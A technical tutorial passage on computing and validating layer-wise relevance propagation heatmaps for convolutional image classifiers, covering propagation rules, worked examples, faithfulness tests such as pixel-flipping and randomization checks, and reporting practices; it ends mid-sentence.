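# Producing reliable layer-wise relevance propagation heatmaps: network architecture, biases, pooling and the first layer

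## How layer-wise relevance propagation computes a heatmap

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. Given an image and a class, it divides the network's score for that class among the pixels. Each pixel receives a number, its relevance, which is positive if the pixel supported the class, negative if it counted against the class, and near zero if it made little difference. The relevances, drawn as an image, form a heatmap. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method.

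Practitioners use such heatmaps mainly to check what a model has learned, because a classifier can reach high accuracy for the wrong reasons. The tutorial *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017; in print 2018) describes an older type of image classifier that recognised horses mostly by a copyright tag found on many of the horse pictures. The problem was not visible in the test accuracy, but it was in the heatmap, where most of the relevance lay on the tag. Such a check requires a reliable heatmap. Speckle, blur or misplaced relevance may reflect what the network computes or may come from the formula that carried the score back to the pixels, and one has to know the arithmetic to tell which.

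### The network

In these image classifiers, a convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input, so that each neuron computes a weighted sum over one small patch. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then sets negative sums to zero. Pooling layers shrink the result by replacing each small window of values with a single number, such as their maximum, average or sum. After several rounds of this come one or more dense layers, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below. The last dense layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

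Apart from pooling and the output, every neuron in such a network follows the same formula:

    a_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k)

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j in the lower layer, w_jk is the weight on its connection to neuron k, and b_k is the bias, a constant learned along with the weights. The formula also covers convolutional neurons, whose weights are zero outside their patch, so the same set of rules can be used for convolutional and dense layers.

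A neural network can be too large for anyone to read the reason for a prediction off its weights. VGG-16, a well-known classifier from 2014, has 138 million weights and needs about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one 224 by 224 pixel image, according to Samek, Arras and colleagues in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. LRP works on one neuron at a time instead of the whole network at once. It divides each neuron's relevance among that neuron's inputs and chains the results together.

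### The backward pass and conservation

LRP first runs the network forward on the image and stores the activations of every layer. It then works backward from the output layer. The user picks a class, usually the predicted one, and LRP sets the relevance of that class's output neuron to its logit and the relevance of all other output neurons to zero. The logit is the natural starting point because it represents the evidence for one class, whereas the softmax probability also changes with the scores of other classes. If the prediction was wrong, Samek and colleagues suggest starting from the true class instead, to show any evidence the network found for it.

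Now the relevance moves down one layer at a time. Write R_k for the relevance of a neuron in the upper layer and R(j←k) for the share of it that goes to neuron j below. LRP imposes one condition on the shares and then adds them up:

    Σ_j R(j←k) = R_k        neuron k hands down exactly what it received
    R_j = Σ_k R(j←k)        neuron j collects its shares from all neurons above

Summing the second line over j and swapping the order of summation gives Σ_j R_j = Σ_k R_k. Total relevance is therefore the same in both layers and, by repeating the argument, in every layer from the logit down to the pixels. This property is called conservation. In the first version of their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare it to current in an electrical circuit, where Kirchhoff's law holds at each node, so the current that enters at one end comes out at the others.

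Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged because the ReLU has one input and one output. Pooling layers require a choice of how to distribute relevance among the inputs in the window. Pixels need separate rules because their values, unlike ReLU activations, can be negative.

Conservation makes sums of relevance meaningful. In a colour image, each pixel has three input values, and adding their relevances gives the relevance of the pixel. Adding the relevances of all pixels inside an object's bounding box gives the share of the score that the object, rather than its background, contributed.

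Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, state that LRP satisfies conservation by construction. This is true of the equations above, but not always of LRP in practice. Samek and colleagues point out that biases can absorb some of the relevance, which then never reaches a pixel, and that some rules deliberately discard relevance to produce a cleaner heatmap. Conservation also doesn't guarantee that a heatmap is right. A rule that split each neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs, ignoring activations and weights, would conserve the total but would not show which inputs mattered.

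### Five rules for the hidden layers

All the common rules start from a_j w_jk, neuron j's contribution to the sum inside neuron k. They differ in how they treat negative contributions and small sums. In the formulas below, w⁺ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise, w⁻ is the weight if negative and zero otherwise, and i runs over all inputs of neuron k.

    LRP-0    R_j = Σ_k  R_k · a_j w_jk / (Σ_i a_i w_ik)

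    LRP-ε    R_j = Σ_k  R_k · a_j w_jk / (Σ_i a_i w_ik ± ε)

    LRP-γ    R_j = Σ_k  R_k · a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk) / (Σ_i a_i (w_ik + γ w⁺_ik))

    LRP-αβ   R_j = Σ_k  R_k · [ α · a_j w⁺_jk / (Σ_i a_i w⁺_ik)
                               − β · a_j w⁻_jk / (Σ_i a_i w⁻_ik) ]

    LRP-z+   R_j = Σ_k  R_k · a_j w⁺_jk / (Σ_i a_i w⁺_ik)

The sign in front of ε matches the sign of the sum, so the term always moves the denominator away from zero. LRP-αβ requires α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0, and LRP-z+ is the case α = 1, β = 0.

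The formulas leave out the bias. Samek and colleagues treat it as one more input, with activation 1 and weight b_k, and include it in every denominator, while Montavon and colleagues omit it from the αβ and z+ rules. When comparing two software packages, it helps to check which version each one implements.

To illustrate the rules, suppose a neuron has three inputs with activations (1, 2, 1), weights (2, 1, −1) and no bias. The inputs contribute 2, 2 and −1, so the neuron's activation is 3. Suppose the relevance it receives from the layer above is also 3. The middle column of the table gives each input's share of this relevance.

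The right-hand column changes only the third weight, from −1 to −3.9. The contributions 2, 2 and −3.9 almost cancel, so the activation is only 0.1, and the arriving relevance is also 0.1.

| Rule | Shares with weights (2, 1, −1), relevance 3 | Shares with weights (2, 1, −3.9), relevance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2, 2, −1 | 2, 2, −3.9 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 1.5, 1.5, −0.75 | 0.18, 0.18, −0.35 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.71, 1.71, −0.43 | 0.10, 0.10, −0.10 |
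| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 3, 3, −3 | 0.10, 0.10, −0.10 |
| LRP-z+ | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.05, 0.05, 0 |

LRP-0, the most literal of the five rules, keeps supporting and opposing evidence in the same proportions as in the neuron's sum. This looks reasonable in the middle column. In the right-hand column, a neuron that barely fired and received almost no relevance sends out shares of 2, 2 and −3.9. These add up to 0.1, so conservation holds, but each share is twenty to forty times as large in magnitude as the neuron's relevance. Many neurons in a network have inputs that nearly cancel, and their large shares of opposite sign appear as noise on neighbouring pixels.

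LRP-ε deals with these neurons by adding ε to the denominator, which multiplies all of a neuron's shares by the same factor, its sum divided by the sum plus ε. With ε = 1, the factor is 3/4 for the first neuron, so 0.75 of the 3 units of relevance disappears. For the second neuron it is 1/11, so over 90 percent disappears. Strong neurons pass on most of their relevance and weak ones pass on very little, which makes the heatmap sparser. The ratio of positive to negative evidence within each neuron stays the same, but relevance is no longer conserved. The right value of ε depends on how large the activations are. A value of 1 is far larger than usual and is used here only to make the effect visible. Samek and colleagues used 0.001 in the language part of a model that answers questions about images. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied ε = 0.1, which it describes as relatively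 large, at every layer of a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of chaotic equations. This damped the neurons with small sums and gave a smoother distribution of relevance.

LRP-γ, one of a family of rules that Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) set out in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, increases the positive weights instead. This enlarges both the positive contributions and the denominator, so the neuron is further from the region where contributions cancel. Negative contributions still count, but less. For the first neuron in the table, the third input's share is −3/(3 + 4γ), which shrinks from −1 at γ = 0, where the rule is the same as LRP-0, to −0.43 at γ = 1 and −0.07 at γ = 10. As γ grows without limit, the rule becomes LRP-z+. The user can therefore choose any setting between LRP-0 and LRP-z+, and each one conserves relevance.

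LRP-z+ removes all negative evidence. If the starting score is positive, every share lies between zero and the relevance the neuron received, which makes the rule very stable. It also has a theoretical basis in deep Taylor decomposition, which derives some LRP rules from Taylor expansions of individual neurons. However, it cannot show which pixels were evidence against the class. In the example, the third input reduced the activation from 4 to 3, but the rule assigns it zero relevance.

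LRP-αβ reintroduces negative evidence in a fixed proportion. With α = 2 and β = 1, every neuron with both positive and negative inputs passes on twice its relevance as support and once its relevance as opposition, however strong or weak the opposition was. The shares in the middle column are therefore 3, 3 and −3, although the negative contribution was only a quarter of the positive ones. The total relevance stays constant because α − β = 1. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026), which sorts LRP rules by whether they preserve this total, finds that LRP-γ does, that αβ rules with any other difference scale it by a constant factor, and that LRP-ε does neither. The total is also not preserved at a neuron with no negative inputs, which has nowhere to send its −β share and so passes on α times its relevance unless the software handles this case.

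The weights α and β apply at every layer, so their effect accumulates. With α = 2 and β = 1, the absolute amount of relevance can triple at each layer, and with α = 3 and β = 2 it can grow fivefold, before shares of opposite sign cancel. Montavon and colleagues saw the effect of these settings in a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With α = 1, all relevance was positive and lay fairly evenly along the strokes. With α = 2, negative relevance made up 5 percent of the total and appeared in sensible places, such as the broken upper loop of an 8. With α = 3, it rose to 30 percent and seemed to fall at random. The direction of the effect follows from the formula, but these results come from one small network in 2017, and the best setting may well differ in a deeper one.

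Layer-wise relevance propagation does not retrain or alter the network, so two heatmaps of the same prediction can differ solely because they use different propagation rules. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) isolates this effect for graph neural networks by running the ε, z+, γ and αβ rules on one fixed model, each time starting from the class logit. Keeping the model and starting point fixed is also sensible when comparing rules on images.

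### The computation in four steps

Applying these formulas one neuron at a time would be slow. Montavon and colleagues show that the z+ rule reduces to four operations on whole layers, two of which any deep learning library already provides, and the same scheme covers LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ. In outline:

    def propagate(layer, a, R, change, eps):
        tmp = copy(layer)
        tmp.weight = change(layer.weight)
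        tmp.bias = 0                          # or keep it, see above
        z = tmp.forward(a)                    # 1. forward
        z = z + eps * where(z >= 0, 1, -1)
        s = R / z                             # 2. divide
        c = tmp.backward(s)                   # 3. backward
        return a * c                          # 4. multiply

The function takes the stored activations at the layer's input and the relevance at its output. The argument `change` selects the rule. It leaves the weights unchanged for LRP-0 and LRP-ε, adds γ times their positive part for LRP-γ, and keeps only their positive part for LRP-z+. A tiny `eps` prevents division by zero, and a larger one gives LRP-ε. The backward step applies the library's ordinary gradient routine for that layer to s, and works for convolutions without extra code.

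For the first neuron above, LRP-z+ uses the positive weights (2, 1, 0), so the forward step gives z = 4. Dividing the neuron's relevance, 3, by z gives s = 0.75. The backward step multiplies s by each weight to give c = (1.5, 0.75, 0), and multiplying c by the activations (1, 2, 1) gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), as in the table.

LRP-αβ requires running the procedure twice, once with positive weights and once with negative ones. Montavon and colleagues estimate that, including the initial forward pass, LRP-z+ takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone, and LRP-αβ with general α and β takes about five times as much.

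### LRP-0 and the gradient

The four steps look a lot like backpropagation, and for LRP-0 the resemblance is exact. Take the ratio of a neuron's relevance to its activation, c_k = R_k / a_k. At the output, relevance and score are the same number, so the ratio is 1. One layer down, LRP-0 gives

    R_j = a_j Σ_k w_jk · R_k / (Σ_i a_i w_ik + b_k)

where this time the bias is in the denominator. For a neuron that fired, the denominator is equal to its activation a_k, and the fraction is therefore c_k. This leaves c_j = Σ_k w_jk c_k, summed over the neurons that fired. That is the chain rule for a ReLU network, so c_j is the derivative of the logit with respect to a_j. Carried down to the input, the relevance of pixel i is

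    R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

which is the pixel value times the gradient, an older and simpler explanation method usually called gradient × input. (Max-pooling fits in if all relevance goes to the largest activation in the window, since the gradient does the same.)

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the equality for LRP-ε in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, and credit two groups with earlier proofs in 2016. Their proof treats ε as negligible; a large ε shrinks the contribution of every path through a weak neuron, as described above. Sarpong and Commey mention the link only for ReLU networks without biases. The two statements are compatible, because what matters is that the denominator equals the activation. This holds when there are no biases, and it also holds when there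 are biases and the rule counts them. In the second case, though, the pixels no longer add up to the logit, since the biases hold part of it. If the network has biases and the rule leaves them out, conservation returns and the equality breaks. (The survey also says that gradient × input adds up to the output only for linear models. This is too strict: Montavon and colleagues show that it does so for every ReLU network without biases.)

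Because of this equality, LRP-0 shares a problem with the gradient in deep networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the border to the next. The number of pieces grows very quickly with depth, so a tiny change to the image can produce a quite different gradient in a deep network even though the score hardly changes. This is known as the shattered gradients problem.

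Montavon and colleagues illustrate the jump with the smallest possible case, a two-layer ReLU network that computes the larger of two positive inputs:

    f = max(0,  0.5·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.5·max(0, x₂ − x₁) + 0.5·max(0, x₁ + x₂))

At the point (1.01, 1), gradient × input assigns (1.01, 0), and at (1, 1.01) it assigns (0, 1.01). All the credit moves from the first input to the second, although the two points are almost identical and the output is the same. LRP-z+ on the same network assigns (0.51, 0.50) at the first point and (0.50, 0.51) at the second, because the third hidden neuron receives both inputs and divides its relevance between them in proportion to their size.

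On MNIST, the same authors found that gradient × input made 38 percent of the total relevance negative, far more than the proportion of pixels that could plausibly be evidence against the digit. Samek and colleagues conclude that LRP-0 suits only simple functions, such as the very top layers of a classifier. The other four rules all depart from the gradient in some way, which makes their heatmaps smoother. A user who switches from LRP-0 to LRP-γ gets a steadier heatmap, but one that no longer corresponds exactly to the network's gradient.

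### Designing the network for explanation

Montavon and colleagues also asked which architectures built from convolutions and ReLUs should work best with LRP, and made three recommendations. The network should have no more dense layers than it needs to be accurate, and those layers should be trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. The network should use sum-pooling liberally, in preference to other kinds of pooling. Training should keep the biases of all convolutional and dense layers at zero or below.

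## Testing whether a heatmap is wrong

A heatmap can look wrong because LRP has misrepresented the network's computation, for instance by assigning relevance to pixels that barely affected the score. The remedy is then a different propagation rule or architecture. A heatmap can also look wrong when it is accurate but the network relies on unexpected evidence, such as a watermark. That network needs different training data, and changing the rule would only hide the problem.

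The copyright tag on the horse pictures shows how to tell the two apart. Montavon and colleagues contrast the classifier that relied on the tag with a deep neural network of similar accuracy, for which LRP placed the relevance on the outline of the horse. Removing the tag from the test images should therefore lower the first classifier's accuracy but not change the deep network's predictions. Any suspicious region can be tested the same way, by covering it and running the network again. If the score falls, the region mattered and the heatmap was right about it. Otherwise the heatmap is suspect, though the image may also contain other evidence that is sufficient on its own, such as a second tag, so all the highlighted regions should be covered together before blaming LRP.

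Test accuracy doesn't show whether a heatmap is wrong, because validation and test images often contain the same misleading correlations as the training images, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They give the example of a pneumonia detector that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. A correct heatmap of that detector would highlight the markers, which would look wrong to a radiologist. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) distinguish "causal validity", which means that changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, from "causability", which means that the explanation gives an expert a clinically meaningful understanding. A heatmap that highlights the hospital marker has causal validity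 but lacks causability.

Checking heatmaps one by one is slow, so some researchers use Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the heatmaps of many images to reveal the different strategies a network uses. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy had trouble with complex features and very small minority groups, so its failure to find a hidden shortcut is weak evidence that the network has none.

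Five tests help show whether LRP itself is at fault, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least work. Checking the layer totals needs only numbers the backward pass has already produced, while testing on a task with known relevant pixels may require training a second network.

### Layer totals

One way to test a heatmap is to add up the relevance at every layer and compare each total with the logit. If the logit is 12 and the totals, from the output down, are 12, 12, 11.9, 7.1 and 7.1, the search for the error can start at the layer where the total drops from 11.9 to 7.1.

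Some loss is normal, since biases and ε absorb relevance. Repeating the backward pass with LRP-0 and leaving the biases out of the denominators tests whether this absorption explains the gap. The totals should then agree to within rounding error. If they don't, the software is probably mishandling a layer, and batch normalization and skip connections are good places to look.

Matching totals do not prove much, because large errors of opposite sign cancel. The shares of 2, 2 and −3.9 in the earlier worked example add up to the correct 0.1, but their absolute values add up to 7.9. For this reason it helps to record the sum of absolute relevances as well. If that sum grows steeply from layer to layer while the ordinary total stays constant, the heatmap will probably be speckled. (LRP-αβ with α = 2 has some of this growth built in.)

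### Two classes side by side

The next test is to compute a heatmap for the predicted class and another for a class whose evidence should lie elsewhere in the image. A photograph with a dog on the left and a cat on the right is ideal. Two breeds of dog are a poor choice because a good network may use nearly the same pixels for both.

If the two heatmaps look the same, the backward pass has probably lost the information that separates the classes. For example, suppose three neurons with activations (1, 2, 1) feed two class outputs, one with weights (2, 1, −1) and the other with weights (2, 1, −3). The logits are 3 and 1.

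| Rule | Shares for class A, logit 3 | Shares for class B, logit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2, 2, −1 | 2, 2, −3 |
| LRP-z+ | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The classes differ only in the size of their negative weights from the third neuron. LRP-z+ ignores negative weights, so it distributes relevance in the same proportions for both classes. Plotting software usually rescales each heatmap to its own maximum, which would make the two images indistinguishable.

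The two heatmaps should share a colour scale in at least one plot. The second class should have a positive logit, because LRP-z+ makes the whole heatmap negative when it starts from a negative score. The cosine similarity between the two heatmaps quantifies how similar they look.

### A slightly shifted image

Two nearly identical images with nearly identical scores should have nearly identical heatmaps. Montavon and colleagues call this continuity and measure it by the largest change in the heatmap relative to the change in the image:

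    max over x ≠ x′ of   ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

Here x and x′ are two images, and R(x) and R(x′) are their heatmaps. The numerator adds up the absolute differences in relevance, and the denominator is the Euclidean distance between the images. A lower value means a more stable explanation.

In the earlier example of a network that computes the larger of two inputs, the two test points lie about 0.0141 apart. Their gradient × input relevances differ by 2.02 in total, so the formula gives a ratio of about 143. Their LRP-z+ relevances differ by only 0.02, which gives a ratio of about 1.4. As the two points move closer together, the ratio for gradient × input grows without limit, while the ratio for LRP-z+ stays at √2.

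Montavon and colleagues showed an image network a handwritten 2, slid it slowly from left to right, and tracked the relevance in each quarter of the picture. The network's score changed smoothly, and so did the relevances from LRP-αβ with α = 2. Relevances from sensitivity analysis, which uses the squared gradient, varied strongly from one position to the next.

Searching all pairs of images is infeasible, so in practice one tries a few shifts of a pixel or two and keeps the worst result. If the object moves, its relevance should move with it. Shifting the second heatmap back before subtracting, or summing the relevance over large blocks as in the sliding experiment, keeps the test from penalizing a perfect explanation for this movement.

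The test also cannot catch a method that produces the same heatmap for every image, since that method would have perfect continuity. Conversely, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that many physical systems respond sharply to small disturbances near a tipping point, so an explanation that changes abruptly there may be correct. Recording the score along with the heatmap helps to distinguish justified changes from errors. A heatmap that changes while the score stays at 10 is suspicious, but a change is reasonable if the score has fallen from 10 to 4.

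### Pixel-flipping

The tests so far can expose a bad heatmap without showing that any heatmap is good. Pixel-flipping checks more directly whether the pixels with high relevance are the ones that drive the score:

1. Sort the pixels, or small patches of pixels, from most to least relevant.
2. Record the network's score.
3. Remove the next patch in the list and record the score again.
4. Repeat until the patches run out, plot the scores and measure the area under the curve.

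A good ordering removes the important patches early, so the score drops fast and the area is small.

Suppose an image has four patches and two heatmaps rank them differently. Removing patches in the order of heatmap A gives scores of 10, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The order of heatmap B gives 10, 9, 7, 3 and 0. Averaging each pair of neighbouring scores gives the area of each step:

    A:  (7 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 3
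    B:  (9.5 + 8 + 5 + 1.5) / 4 = 6

The ordering from heatmap A is better. Both curves start with the same image and end with everything removed, so the difference between them comes from the order of removal. A few random orderings would provide a baseline. If they also average about 6 on this image, heatmap B is no better than chance.

Montavon and colleagues ran pixel-flipping on MNIST, blackening 4 by 4 patches and averaging over many digits. LRP and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive values) both did better than sensitivity analysis and a simple Taylor expansion. LRP-αβ with α = 2 did best. Montavon and colleagues attribute this to its placing patches that count against the class last in the ordering, so that they stay in the image and keep lowering the score. Pixel-flipping therefore somewhat favours rules that keep negative relevance,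 even if the user only wants to locate the supporting evidence.

Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the patches, so multiplying every relevance by ten doesn't change the result, and neither does halving the relevance of every patch. Sarpong and Commey describe a complementary metric, infidelity, that tests the amounts. For a relevance heatmap, this essentially means removing some pixels, comparing their summed relevance with the drop in the score, and squaring the difference. If the removed pixels have a total relevance of 3 and the score drops by 2, the error is 1. The heatmap's infidelity is the average error over many random removals.

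### What replaces the removed pixels

Removing a pixel from an image means replacing it with something, and the choice of replacement can decide the result. On MNIST the background is black, so blackening part of a stroke leaves a plausible picture of an incomplete digit. In a photograph, a black square adds four sharp edges. The training images contained no such squares, so the network's score may fall because of the square rather than the missing content. Following a speckled heatmap scatters small squares across the image, which creates more of these edges than clearing one compact region, so black patches may make that heatmap seem better than it is.

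Blurring avoids sharp edges but leaves colour and coarse shape in place. If the network recognises a fire engine mainly by its redness, blurring it hardly lowers the score, so a correct heatmap gets a poor result. Inpainting fills the gap with content that matches the surroundings. This usually looks most natural, but it may restore the evidence that the test is supposed to remove, and a learned inpainting model needs its own validation.

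Montavon and colleagues advise keeping the altered image as realistic as possible. They report that researchers working on photographs have used grey patches, random noise and Gaussian blur, with patches of up to 19 by 19 pixels. For tissue images, Innani and colleagues recommend blur, inpainting from neighbouring tissue or small colour changes, and advise against black or solid-colour masks.

A simple control is to replace a patch of empty background. If blacking out the patch lowers the score from 10 to 7 but blurring it lowers the score only to 9.9, about three units of any drop with black may have nothing to do with the content removed. A better check is to run pixel-flipping with two kinds of replacement. A heatmap that outperforms another with both is probably better, but if the ranking changes with the replacement, the test provides little evidence about LRP.

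The remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, masks the most relevant pixels throughout the dataset, trains a new network on the masked images and checks whether accuracy falls further than it does with random masks. Because the new network is trained on masked images, their unfamiliarity no longer distorts the result. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests, though it requires a great deal of computation. It also has a drawback for diagnosing a single heatmap, because the retrained network may use different evidence from the network that produced the heatmap.

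### Tasks where the relevant pixels are known

A practitioner who knows in advance which pixels matter can check the heatmap against them. Bounding boxes are the easiest source of this knowledge. In the "pointing game", a heatmap passes if its most relevant pixel lies inside the box around the object. But the box shows where a person would look. For the horse classifier that relied on the copyright tag, a correct heatmap would fail the pointing game, and a false heatmap that highlighted the horse would pass. More generally, Sarpong and Commey point out that using such metrics conflates agreement with people and agreement with the model.

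A safer test is to add a known cue to the training data. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol from text classification in which researchers insert a cue word, confirm that the trained model uses it, and then check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. For images, the cue could be a small coloured square on every training picture of one class. The confirmation step is essential. If adding the square to other pictures doesn't change the prediction, the network has not learned to use it, and a heatmap that ignores it is right.

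Montavon and colleagues suggest an easier approach when heatmaps for the real task are hard to judge. They chose their LRP settings on MNIST, where anyone can see which strokes identify a digit, and then applied them to a network that recognises handwritten letters. The heatmaps had a similar share of negative relevance in both tasks. The letter heatmaps highlighted the upper triangle of an A and gave negative relevance to a badly written B whose vertical bar stood too far from its curves. The approach assumes that the two tasks need similar networks, so settings chosen on MNIST may not suit a deep network for photographs.

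The most exact reference in recent work comes from physics. The Lorenz-63 network in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* has three hidden layers and forecasts the system's three variables a short time ahead. Since the equations are known, the authors could calculate how strongly each input really affects each output and compare the explanations with those values at 500 points. They also compared the LRP rules with gradient × input on the same network:

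| Rule | Correlation with gradient × input, signed | Correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| LRP-γ | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| LRP-z+ | 0.68 | 0.50 |

LRP-z+ departs much further from gradient × input than the other two, even though only one layer used it and the rest used LRP-ε. The network is the same throughout, so the difference comes from the rule. The comparison doesn't show that LRP-z+ would be worse for a deep image classifier, where the gradient itself is noisy.

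The comparison with the equations is harder to interpret, because a mismatch may mean either that the explanation misrepresents the network or that the network learned the wrong physics. Agreement was poorest in the regions where the forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly in these calm regions, so a network can forecast well with quite unrealistic sensitivities. An explanation that disagrees with the equations there may still describe the network accurately. Planted evidence avoids this ambiguity if someone has checked that the network uses it.

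### The dispute over randomization tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests based on the idea that a heatmap should depend on what the network has learned, and so should change when that learning is destroyed. The weight test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, for example layer by layer from the output of an Inception v3 image classifier down to its input, and measures how similar each new map is to the original. The label test trains a network on randomly shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

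In Sarpong and Commey's summary, the plain gradient and gradient × input pass both tests. Guided backpropagation fails both, so its attractive, sharp-edged maps depend little on what the network has learned. LRP-ε passes the weight test, as expected, because with a small ε it is practically the same as gradient × input on a ReLU network. The summary has no separate entries for LRP-γ, LRP-αβ or LRP-z+, and the result for LRP-ε does not apply to them.

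In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) object to using the weight test to rank methods. They observed that its rankings differ from those given by measures of faithfulness to the model's output, a group that includes pixel-flipping, and they attribute the difference to two flaws in the test.

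One flaw is that the test randomizes layers from the top down. The lower layers keep their trained weights, so their activations do not change. A channel with large activations is likely to contribute strongly to the output even when the layers above it are random, so a correct explanation of the partly randomized network should still resemble the explanation of the original network.

In LRP, a neuron's relevance is its activation a_j times a multiplier c_j that comes from the layers above, so randomizing those layers changes only c_j. Suppose four neurons have activations (1, 2, 1, 8), and their multipliers are (1, 1, 2, 1) before randomization and (1.2, 0.8, 1, 0.9) after it. The correlation between the two sets of multipliers is only 0.10, but the resulting relevances, (1, 2, 2, 8) and (1.2, 1.6, 1, 7.2), have a correlation of 0.99. Multipliers stay positive like this under LRP-z+, whereas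 under LRP-0 they can change sign and alter the heatmap much more. LRP-z+ may therefore do badly on the weight test because of a property that has little to do with whether its heatmaps are right.

The other flaw is in the similarity measures. The test gives higher scores when the maps before and after randomization are less similar, and noise easily lowers their similarity. Binder and colleagues show that uninformative maps, in which the pixels do not vary together, readily obtain high scores. A noisy explanation of a trained network can therefore score higher than a smooth and accurate one.

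The argument favors LRP, which Binder helped develop, but anyone can check the arithmetic. It also narrows what the weight test can be used for. If a heatmap stays the same after every layer is randomized, including the lowest, it reflects the image and not the network, and no one should use it. If the heatmap changes, it has met a minimum requirement. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the tests necessary but not sufficient. How much a heatmap changes when only the top layers are randomized is a poor reason to prefer one propagation rule to another.

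### From symptom to likely cause

When the tests point to LRP or the architecture, the heatmap's appearance often helps narrow down the cause. Montavon and colleagues name noisy first-layer filters and a large stride in the first convolution as sources of visual defects. Most of the other causes in this table follow from the LRP rules' formulas.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
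| Diffuse map, relevance everywhere | Several dense layers, or LRP-z+ spreading relevance over many weak inputs | Pixel-flipping against random orderings: the network may really use the whole image |
| Same map for all classes | Dense layers combined with a rule that drops negative weights | Use LRP-0 in the top layers and compare two classes again |
| Missing total | Biases, a large ε, or a layer the software mishandles | Find the layer where the total falls |
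| Regular grid | Large stride in the first convolution, or pooling | Compare the grid spacing with the stride |
| Speckle | LRP-0 in a deep network, or noisy first-layer filters | See whether the sum of absolute relevances grows sharply, and in which layer |
| Jumps under small shifts | A rule close to the gradient, or max-pooling that sends everything to one input | Check that the score itself stays steady |
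| Blank dark regions | A rule that multiplies relevance by the pixel value in the first layer | Look up which pixel value the network receives as zero |

The last symptom can be misleading. A rule that multiplies by the pixel value gives zero relevance to any zero-valued pixel, even if the network uses that pixel's darkness as evidence. If the software first subtracts the average colour from each image, pixels of that colour become zero, and the blank regions appear in mid-tones instead.

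### What authors should report

Several works from 2026 ask authors to disclose more about their heatmaps. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, which they present as a suggestion and not an agreed standard. For methods such as LRP, they treat four things as necessary to define the result:

- the model and the exact score that the heatmap explains, such as a logit or a probability
- what counts as a feature, and how the authors processed the values for display, including any clipping, smoothing or removal of signs
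- which mathematical properties hold, such as conservation
- the propagation rule.

As supporting evidence, the checklist calls for the result of at least one randomization test, one measure of faithfulness, one measure of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. The paper's 105 references do not include the critique by Binder and colleagues, so anyone who follows the checklist should be careful not to read too much into the randomization result.

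Innani and colleagues also want papers to include the propagation rules and a faithfulness test, such as ROAR or a deletion curve (also called a pixel-flipping curve). They recommend showing a gradient-based and a perturbation-based method together and describing where the two disagree. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* adds that researchers should justify their choice of rule for each layer.

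To reproduce an LRP heatmap, another researcher needs to know which rule and parameter each layer used, whether the denominators included the biases, how relevance passed through the pooling layers and into the pixels, and whether the network was rewritten beforehand. A short table can hold these details, along with the software version. The name "LRP-ε" alone is not enough because, depending on the value of ε, the result can range from practically unmodified gradient × input to a map that has lost most of its relevance.

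## Convolutional and dense layers

Montavon and colleagues advise using few dense layers because relevance propagated back through many of them loses its connection to the predicted class. Convolutional layers are less prone to this, mainly because each neuron takes input from only a small patch. Whichever propagation rule is used, a neuron in a 3 by 3 convolution with stride 1 can send relevance at most one position in any direction. After three such layers, the relevance has moved at most three positions, so relevance that started near a dog's head is still near it.

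Each neuron in a dense layer is connected to the layer's entire input. In VGG-16, a neuron in the last convolutional layer is connected to only 9 of the 196 positions in its input, while a neuron in the first dense layer is connected to all 49 positions of a 7 by 7 grid. Each of those 49 positions has 512 features, so the dense neuron has 25,088 inputs. LRP-z+ gives a share of the neuron's relevance to every active input with a positive weight.

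The ReLU also helps LRP in both dense and convolutional layers. Because activations after a ReLU are never negative, each contribution a_j w_jk has the same sign as its weight. LRP-γ and LRP-z+ can therefore favour supporting evidence by favouring positive weights. Inactive neurons receive no relevance, so the heatmap shows features that are present in the image.

### How dense layers mix the classes

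Suppose two classes read the same two features, each with activation 1. Class A has weights (1, 0.9) and class B has weights (0.9, 1), so both logits are 1.9. LRP-z+ assigns (1, 0.9) to the features for class A and (0.9, 1) for class B. The cosine similarity of these two explanations is

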